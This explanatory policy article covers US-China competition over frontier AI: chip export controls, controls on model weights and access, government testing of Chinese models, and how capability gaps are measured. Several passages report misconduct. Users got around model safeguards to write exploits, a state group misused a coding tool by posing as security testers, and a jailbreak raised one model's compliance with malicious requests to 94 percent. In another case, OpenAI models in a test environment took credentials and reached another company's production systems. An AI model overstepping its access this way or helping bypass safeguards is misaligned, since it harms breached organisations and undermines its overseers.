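# Western governments' concern about frontier AI and the competition with China over advanced models

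## What governments worry about and what they can restrict

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Since 2022, Western governments have come to treat these models, and the chips used to train and run them, as a matter of national security. The United States has gone furthest. It limits which chips China may buy, and in 2026 it also limited who could use certain models.

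Limits on foreign access to a model can also cut off American users. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a license before supplying its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that the department acted because users could get around the models' protections and have them find unknown software flaws and write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into control of a machine. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

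By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it could build exploits from start to finish on its own, as an earlier version of Mythos could, and that simple tricks got past its protections. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their criticism of the protections deserves some caution. The hacking ability is less in doubt, because Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and its own published scores put GLM-5.3 close to the leading American models. Whether the June order achieved anything depends on what Washington wanted from it, and governments issue such orders for several reasons that are easy to confuse.

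### How developers make a model and release it

Developers train AI models on many thousands of specialized chips wired together in data centers. The training data is text, code and images, and increasingly also exercises whose answers a computer can check. During training, the model produces an output, and the training program compares it with the desired one and adjusts a very large set of numbers in the model so that the next attempt comes a little closer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, which is why governments care about chips. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it.

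A model's weights are the numbers that remain at the end of training. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. People can copy weights like any other files, but a model of that size needs a set of data-center processors just to answer questions, which anyone with the money can rent.

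Most users never handle a model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access to the model as a service, which lets it monitor use and cut people off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" rather than "open-source" because developers who publish weights usually hold back the training data and much of the code. Outsiders can modify such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Licenses do little to control how they modify it. Meta's license terms prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

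Whether a developer publishes a model's weights determines which safeguards can work. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. But the screening and monitoring are part of the developer's service. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that such measures require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but people who have them can often remove it through further training without much effort. Özcan and her co-authors add that well-meaning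 users sometimes do this by accident while adapting a model to their own purposes. So once the weights are published, a government can learn rather little from a model's resistance to clever prompts. NIST, the American standards agency, warned alongside its results for an earlier Z.ai model that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they looked in the test.

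Publication is also irreversible. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw in an open model, it can't patch or withdraw the copies people already have, as it could with a closed model. It can only publish a better version and hope people switch. There are still good reasons to publish, and AISI lists several: users keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to their own work, pay only for the computing, and know that no supplier will change the model they use. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

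The leading American developers are Anthropic (Claude, including the Mythos and Fable models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI makes Grok. These companies keep their best models closed. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen), which have published the weights of many of their strongest models. Moonshot published another model's weights in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The difference reflects commercial habit more than nationality, since America's Meta pioneered the open release of large models and France's Mistral also publishes weights.

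### Chips, weights and the running service

A state can restrict the chips, the transfer of the weights, or access to the service.

Chips are physical goods that only a few firms can make well, and customs officers can count them. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. A developer short of chips trains smaller models or trains less often, and it serves fewer customers because answering each request also uses chips. These restrictions are slow and blunt. They do not affect chips already in China, and they cannot single out hacking, because the same chips can train a model to break into networks or to translate contracts. They also cannot keep a given level of ability out of reach permanently, because the computing needed to reach it keeps falling. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that "a determined state can always build last year's model,"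 so the restrictions offer little reassurance to a government worried about what that model can do.

Governments can restrict a finished model by controlling the export of its weights. An American rule of January 2025 did this for the most advanced closed models, with the threshold set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, but the next administration withdrew it before its main obligations took effect. The rule probably could not have covered open models, since a license requirement cannot control a file that anyone can already download. It can stop a deliberate transfer, such as an American company installing its best model in a data center abroad, but preventing theft depends on the developer's security.

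Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and Washington had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. The comparison holds for published weights but fits closed models less well. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but building a frontier model from one would also require an enormous number of chips.

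The June order restricted access to the running service, the remaining lever. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who regard it as the first time a government enforced export controls against the use of a running model. Until then, the United States had not generally counted foreign use of a software service hosted there as an export. An access order works within days, and the government can reverse it or exempt chosen customers. But a developer has trouble telling who its customers are. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group ran an espionage campaign through Anthropic's coding tool by passing the work off as defensive security testing. A rule about nationality would have helped only if Anthropic had known who held the accounts. An access order also shuts out honest users, including people in allied countries who use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

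The US government can dictate whom Anthropic serves and where it keeps its weights, but it has no such power over Moonshot. Of the three levers, only chip controls directly limit what a Chinese developer can build. Access rules limit Chinese developers indirectly, because a developer without access to a more capable model cannot train its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. The US government could also forbid American companies to use Chinese weights, and was considering this according to reports in July 2026, but criminals would presumably still download them.

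### Four worries, and what "catching up" means for each

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 looks bad to a hospital's security staff, but it may look rather good to a European ministry that lost access to its American model overnight in June. Both reactions are reasonable because the hospital and the ministry have different worries, and China "catching up" means something different for each.

In June, officials worried most about misuse, in which criminals or a hostile state's hackers use a model to break into networks or, as biologists fear, to help make a pathogen. This risk depends mainly on whether the attacker can get another model good enough for the task the restriction was meant to prevent, and whether that model's safeguards hold. China's general standing in AI matters little here. The substitute may be well short of the frontier, since Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run attacks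 seen so far got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which takes no great skill. A mediocre model that anyone can download may therefore do more harm than an excellent one that stays inside a laboratory in Beijing.

Delay is still useful given this worry. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix problems before everyone has the same abilities. Officials therefore want to know the lag, which is how many months after a leading model first reached a given level another group's best model matched it. A restriction that delays others by six months is worth having if defenders use that time, but it may be worse than no restriction if it also shuts defenders out.

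Companies are unreliable sources on how dangerous their products are. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about dangerous models serve to impress investors. Companies are even more tempted to exaggerate the danger of a competitor's model. Much therefore depends on two government testing bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Both bodies test whether models can find and exploit flaws, and AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where they have to carry out a multi-step attack. In July 2026 the two bodies jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network in that assessment had no active defenders, and the testers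 switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to find the limit of what the models could do, so the scores describe something more dangerous than an ordinary customer gets.

Those tests are for misuse, and they are much less useful for judging a rival's military or economic advantage. *Red Lines* (2026), an American policy report, calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. This concern is about how the two countries compare, so a gap of a few months could matter even if both had long since passed every threshold that worries a hospital. The relevant model is the best one that the Chinese armed forces or Chinese industry can use, whether or not anybody outside has seen it. The country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model, so chip controls may retain some value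 even after Chinese models catch up. An open release limits any advantage China gets from a model, because it gives American firms and agencies the same model that Chinese ones have.

The third worry is loss of control, meaning that a model acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. This worry exists in China too, where the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses risks including deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by machines. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed to be sealed, had obtained credentials and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski find this unhelpful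 because people had disabled the safeguards and isolated the environment badly, and the models followed their instructions to find a way through a computer system. Their account is fair about blame, but they also write that a system with no grasp of its operator's intent will take whatever route exists to its goal, which is close to what people mean when they worry about loss of control.

On either reading, limits on foreign customers would not have helped, because no customer was involved. This risk depends on how many developers have models that need careful containment and whether competition makes them hurry, and hardly at all on which country is ahead. A Chinese developer that catches up adds one more place where containment can fail, and it may also make an American developer less willing to stop and check. A lead reduces this risk only if the leader would use it to be more careful.

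Dependence on a foreign supplier mainly worries governments outside the United States and China. Those two countries control about nine-tenths of the computing power behind frontier AI, so a British hospital or a French ministry mostly buys from abroad and can lose access at short notice. After the June order, the French president said that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that, despite decades of alliance, Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because Washington might deny it the GPS signal in a crisis.

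Such a state can benefit from China's catching up if the Chinese model is open-weight, good enough for the work at hand and run on domestic machines. A service hosted in China would still leave a foreign government able to cut off access. Having the weights doesn't remove all the risk, because they may contain hidden faults and Beijing could decide to keep the next generation in China. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep both copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained and the machines to run them.

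## October 2022 to late 2025: chip controls and the arrival of DeepSeek

American officials began with chips, and at first they were more concerned about weapons laboratories than AI companies. On October 7, 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a license for selling advanced AI chips to anyone in China, and said it would normally refuse. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the requirement mainly by citing the surveillance of Chinese citizens and the Chinese military's potential use of supercomputers to model nuclear explosions and design hypersonic missiles, and it treats AI as one of several uses for such machines.

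Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States used to think it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible." He also thought export controls could wear down an adversary, citing Russia, which was putting dishwasher chips into military equipment after that year's sanctions.

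### Denying China the chips

Officials hoped to preserve the American lead by denying China the chips used to train large models. Training links thousands of these chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results, so BIS restricted only chips that reached limits on both computing speed and data exchange. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives these limits as 300 trillion operations a second and 600 gigabytes a second. The second limit exempted video game chips, which are fast but don't need to exchange data quickly with other chips.

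The rule covered every buyer in China because narrower rules had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, but the centers kept buying them through shell companies and using them in later machines. China's policy of "military-civil fusion," which gives the armed forces access to commercial technology, also made it hard to tell which customers were civilian.

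A ban on chip sales alone might have helped China's own chip designers, who could hardly compete with Nvidia, an American company with about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. So the administration also restricted chip design software, chipmaking machines and those machines' components. It also claimed authority over foreign factories that used American tools. The limits on machines even covered a level of manufacturing that SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had already reached. CSIS called this "strangling with an intent to kill."

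To keep selling to China, Nvidia soon designed two chips, the A800 and H800, that stayed just under the limits, mainly by exchanging data more slowly. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), BIS came to accept that chips allowed under its first rule could train models nearly as well as the best chips. In October 2023, BIS replaced the limit on data exchange with limits on total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, and performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area. The density limit stops buyers from combining many small chips that each fall below the total performance limit.

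The new rule covered the A800 and H800, but Chinese companies kept the ones they had already bought. Smugglers had also brought in restricted chips, and CSIS estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 were already in the country. BIS extended its license requirements to more than 40 other countries to make it harder to route chips through them to China. It knew that Chinese companies were renting chips in foreign data centers but did not stop them. By December 2024, each new round of controls mostly closed gaps in the previous one. That month, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and put another 140 Chinese entities on its list of restricted customers.

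### Bletchley and the testing institutes

Other officials had meanwhile begun to worry about the models themselves, whoever built them. In November 2023, the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Including China made sense because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever it is built. But this cooperation contrasted with the chip controls, which Washington had tightened two weeks before.

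Around the summit, Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute. Until then, governments had largely relied on the companies selling AI models to tell them whether the models were dangerous. The institutes hired people who could run their own tests, and in late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies took part voluntarily. An American executive order of October 2023 did impose one duty, to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. During 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and the institutes became today's AISI and CAISI. CAISI, founded partly out of concern about American models, also began assessing Chinese ones, which gave it a role in the competition with China.

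### The AI Diffusion framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration addressed both concerns in a single rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) discusses chemical and biological weapons and powerful cyberattacks, as well as the need to keep frontier model training in the United States and closely allied countries. The rule limited chip sales to most of the world and, for the first time, put the weights of certain models under export control.

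BIS created a new category for these weights, ECCN 4E091, with the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the executive order. The category also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad on chips made with American technology. Open-weight models were exempt. So was any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training compute was above the threshold. Under this second exemption, every strong open release from any country would have reduced the number of American models that the rule protected.

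For chips, the framework sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany | No license needed |
| Second | Most of the world | Licenses normally granted until the country reached its cap, then refused |
| Third | China, Russia, North Korea and other countries under arms embargo | Licenses normally refused, whatever the quantity |

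Large cloud companies could get a general permit to build data centers abroad if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and close partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. BIS evidently wanted to stop China from getting computing power through third countries, and also to keep the largest clusters of chips from being built in places like the Persian Gulf.

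US allies objected to the rule. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 of the EU's 27 members in the second tier, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, and records the objection that the rule split the EU's single market into different classes. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes the same complaint. European researchers worried that the limits might derail plans to train models on the EU's own supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025).

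The Trump administration withdrew the framework on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials objected that the framework burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. They promised a replacement, but Woodward and Rogoyski found that none followed. Nobody therefore knows whether the controls on weights would have worked. The law under which the bureau wrote those controls stayed in force, and the Commerce Department relied on it for the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

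### What R1 showed about chips and cost

On January 20, 2025, a week after BIS announced the framework, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced models of this kind only four months earlier, and DeepSeek reported scores close to OpenAI's in mathematics and programming. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than expected. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

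Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's estimate that it cost about $5.6 million to train V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The estimate covered only the final training run, and DeepSeek said openly that it left out earlier research and experiments. The figure is believable for that run, but starting a company that could build R1 would cost more, because the company would also have to pay for research, staff and chips.

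Even so, the run was small. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights that a model uses at a time by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

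This is about a thirtieth of the Diffusion framework's threshold. A government that watched only for very large training runs would have missed V3. V3 needed less computing power largely because it uses only a small part of the model at a time, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek didn't invent the design, but R1 popularized it in large open models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China.

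DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's H800 chips for both V3 and R1, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit under the first limits and could legally sell it to China until October 2023, so R1 is good evidence that the first version of the controls had a loophole. It is much weaker evidence about the later versions, which had hardly had time to take effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

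The controls, along with much lower spending, seem to have kept Chinese training runs smaller. Luong puts the largest American run of 2025, for Grok 4, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the largest Chinese run, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The gap in what the models could do was far smaller. Officials in 2022 were right that they could limit China's computing power, but they overestimated how much this would hold back its models.

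American policy may also have pushed Chinese developers toward open models. Jin and colleagues studied the weeks around major American policy announcements, counting how often programmers copied language-model projects to work on them. Copying rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers in China and by 0.012 in the United States. Chinese researchers also turned more toward methods that save computing power. But interest in language models was growing fast everywhere, and China's government had encouraged open-source software well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up a change that had other causes too.

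### Washington turns to promoting American models

The administration responded inconsistently to R1. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, the chip Nvidia had made for China after the 2023 rules. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a similar chip from AMD, on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the disagreement over such sales. Supporters hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Opponents thought the chips would fill a gap China could not yet fill itself, and some former officials disliked that the government had exchanged a security decision for revenue.

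The AI Action Plan came out in between, in July 2025. It called for better enforcement of the chip controls, but it put at least as much weight on getting other countries to use American technology. The US government would help companies sell allied countries everything from hardware to finished applications. The plan also encouraged American developers to publish open-weight models, because these could become the standard in business and research worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019.

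This did not strictly contradict the Diffusion framework, which had exempted open weights. But between January and July, officials' concern had shifted from who might get hold of American models to whether enough people would choose them.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, within days of the publication of the White House's AI Action Plan. By March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. The best Chinese open model had overtaken the best American one on quality tests in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, about seven months before Chinese models took the lead in downloads.

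Download counts are a rough measure, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge. An automated program may download the same model thousands of times, while a company serving millions of customers may need to download it only once. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which can run on an ordinary computer, account for about three-quarters of all downloads, and Alibaba's small Qwen models are especially popular. The totals are useful for seeing whose models programmers build on, but of little use for judging who has the most dangerous model. Other evidence also shows programmers building on Chinese models. By February 2026, 70 percent of new adaptations of open models started from a Chinese one, compared with 10 percent in November 2023. American developers did better with large models, and gpt-oss was unusually popular for its size.

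Luong argues that popularity of this kind creates two feedback loops. In the first, a developer publishes a model, others adapt and improve it, the developer and its rivals learn from their work, and the better models attract more users. Low prices also attract users. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 and had the same score on a widely used index. In the second loop, cheap models make it worthwhile to put AI into factories, warehouses and robots, which produce training data for the next models that nobody can collect from the internet. American chip controls affect the first loop by making training harder, but they hardly affect the second, because a factory can run a modest model on modest chips.

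The first loop, in which developers learn from outsiders' adaptations of their open models, is more plausible than the second, which relies on factory data. Outsiders have adapted Chinese models widely, making more than 100,000 versions of Qwen alone. But a developer that releases its weights can't see what most users do with them, so it learns only from what they publish. China has the factories for the second loop, but Luong shows mainly that the government wants it and has prepared for it. The claim that factory data will make Chinese models better than American ones is still a forecast.

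### CAISI tests the Chinese models

The Action Plan also directed CAISI to examine Chinese models. CAISI's first large report, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. All three trailed the best American models, most clearly in hacking and software engineering. CAISI also found that R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

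In November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The published results put it beside the DeepSeek models and two from OpenAI. These are some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
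| Cybench (hacking-contest problems) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

R1 looks much less formidable here than it did to investors in January. It answered most of the science questions but could fix only a quarter of the software faults. Good answers to exam questions had made it seem closer to the frontier than it was, at least for work that needs many steps and tools. Kimi K2 Thinking shows a milder version of the same pattern. It came within about three points of GPT-5 on science but was more than 33 points behind on Cybench, where even gpt-oss, a free American model, beat it.

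CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. Most of the scores fit that description, although the model gained almost 14 points on CVE-Bench. A month after release, users had downloaded it a tenth as often as R1 at the same age, so the best Chinese model was no longer the most widely used. CAISI also checked for censorship, as the Action Plan had called for. On the topics tested, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

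At the end of 2025, American officials could therefore believe that they had a clear lead in the areas that mattered most for security, and that winning users was the more urgent problem. The scores supported the first belief for the moment, but the best Chinese result on CVE-Bench had nearly doubled in the ten months from R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI reported the American lead in percentage points, which do not show how many months ahead the American models were.

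## Early 2026: how the gap between American and Chinese models is measured

In the spring of 2026, estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones ranged from almost nothing to eight months. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, put the two countries nearly level. In late April DeepSeek released its V4 model with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that put its own lag at three to six months. About a week later CAISI (2026) estimated eight months for the same model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had already found an average lag of seven months since 2023. It then found a lag of only four months when it compared open-weight models with closed ones.

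| Source | Models compared | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Best American and best Chinese model, March 2026 | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 39 points, or "2.7%" |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro and leading American models, April 2026 | Reasoning tests that DeepSeek chose | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | Nine tests in five subjects, two with non-public questions | About 8 months |
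| Epoch AI | Best model of each country, 2023 to 2025 | Index combining many tests | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed model, January to May 2026 | The same index | 4 months on average |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests and from the way people count the months.

### The gap in level and the lag in time

Suppose that every model has a single score for overall ability. Let U(t) be the score of the best American model released by date t, and C(t) the score of the best Chinese one. The gap in level is the difference between them on one date:

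G(t) = U(t) − C(t)

The lag is the time since an American model first reached the level that China's best model has now:

L(t) = t − (the earliest date s at which U(s) ≥ C(t))

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and Epoch scored it at 151.6. The first American model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on November 18, 2025, so the lag was five months. The best American model on April 20 was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7, so the gap was about six points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4, and the gap grew to almost eight points. The lag was still five months, because it depends only on when American models passed China's current level.

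A Chinese release can change the lag overnight. Before Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model in Epoch's table was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, with a score of 149.9. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, so the lag on April 19 was more than eight months. On April 20, Kimi K2.6 reduced it to five months, although it raised the best Chinese score by less than two points. A lag measured on a single day therefore depends partly on how recently a model was released.

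The measured gap also depends on how ties are treated. Epoch counts from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one, and it treats scores within one point as equal. By that rule GLM-5.1 equals GPT-5, and no American model clearly passed GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro in November. So when Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in early April, it was eight months behind GPT-5, the first American model at its level, but less than five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the first to clearly pass that level. CAISI also judged V4 to be about as good as GPT-5, and counted from GPT-5's release. If it had used Epoch's method, and if its own tests also showed no clear American progress that autumn, its estimate would have been closer to five months. The time since GPT-5's release is more useful to a government that wants to know how long defenders have had an ability before others got it.

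Neither way of counting predicts when Chinese developers will reach the present American level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a July analysis by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), calls this the forward-looking gap and estimates it by extending the trend line of Chinese scores to the estimated score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April for selected organizations only. The trend line reaches that score 11 months after the announcement, about twice the backward-looking lag at the time. The forecast depends on the strong assumption that the trends will hold for most of a year. But a government deciding whether to restrict a new model needs this estimate to judge how long the restriction would keep others from gaining the same ability.

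### How many tests become one score

Individual tests don't track progress well for long. A test that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and the older models all score zero on a test hard enough for the newest. Developers also report results on different tests, so two models may have few results in common. Epoch and CAISI both address these problems with methods from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The theory uses the pattern of who got which questions right to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time.

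The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each whole test as an exam. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model m should get on a benchmark b, "benchmark" being the field's word for a standard test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on the first and 25 percent on the second. At 150 it should score 59 and 72 percent. ARC-AGI is therefore more useful for telling which of two similar models is stronger when both are near that difficulty. It is almost useless for comparing models far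 above or far below it, because they all score close to 100 percent or close to zero.

A program then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The program had no data on release dates or training compute, yet the estimated capabilities of the best models rose fairly steadily over time, which is some reassurance that the index measures something real.

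The scale has no natural zero because, as Ho and colleagues point out, adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Its *FAQ* explains that a score of 150 therefore means "as good as GPT-5" and that only differences between scores are meaningful.

CAISI works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. It doesn't give tasks slopes, so it treats them all as equally good at telling models apart. CAISI reports capabilities on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI rounds this to a threefold increase for every 200 points. If one model has even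 odds of solving a task, or a 50 percent chance, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a 91 percent chance.

A single overall score does not show which tasks a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that used images. An overall score could therefore overstate or understate a model's hacking ability. The statistical methods are also open to doubt. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that the standard tools were built for human exams, while AI tests involve fewer test-takers, far more questions, and abilities that may cluster together. CAISI fitted its statistical model to 35 AI systems, so small differences between their scores may be unreliable.

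Scores also change as new results come in. DeepSeek's V3.2 was 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3 in the table Epoch published with its seven-month estimate, but only 0.8 points below it in the table published with the four-month estimate. Because Epoch uses a one-point tolerance, V3.2 went from trailing o3 to matching it, though neither model had changed. This matters because GPT-5, the next American model clearly ahead of o3, came almost four months after o3.

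### Stanford's near parity

The Stanford researchers took their scores from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The researchers describe this as an American lead of 2.7 percent and call the gap "effectively closed." The finding was widely reported, including in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

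The percentage means very little because Arena's scale, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero. It is calculated by dividing 39 points by 1,464. With the same models and votes, the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent if Arena added 1,000 points to every score and grow to 8.4 percent if it subtracted 1,000.

The 39 points do mean something. Arena scores are also Elo-like, so the difference gives the share of votes that the better model should win:

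1 / (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) ≈ 0.56

People can be expected to prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. That lead is small enough to call "near parity", but only for the kind of question people bring to Arena. Both models answer many of these questions well, and the vote then depends on taste. Arena had already shown near parity in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was five points behind the best American model, but later that year R1 fixed only a quarter of the software faults in CAISI's test.

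Stanford HAI shares some of these doubts. The report cites research suggesting that companies can privately test several versions of a model on Arena, and that training on extra data from the site improves a model's standing there. It also warns about benchmarks in general, citing a review that found 42 percent of the questions in a widely used mathematics test invalid. These warnings appear in the same chapter as the claim that the gap has closed, but the news coverage mostly left them out.

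### Epoch's seven months and four months

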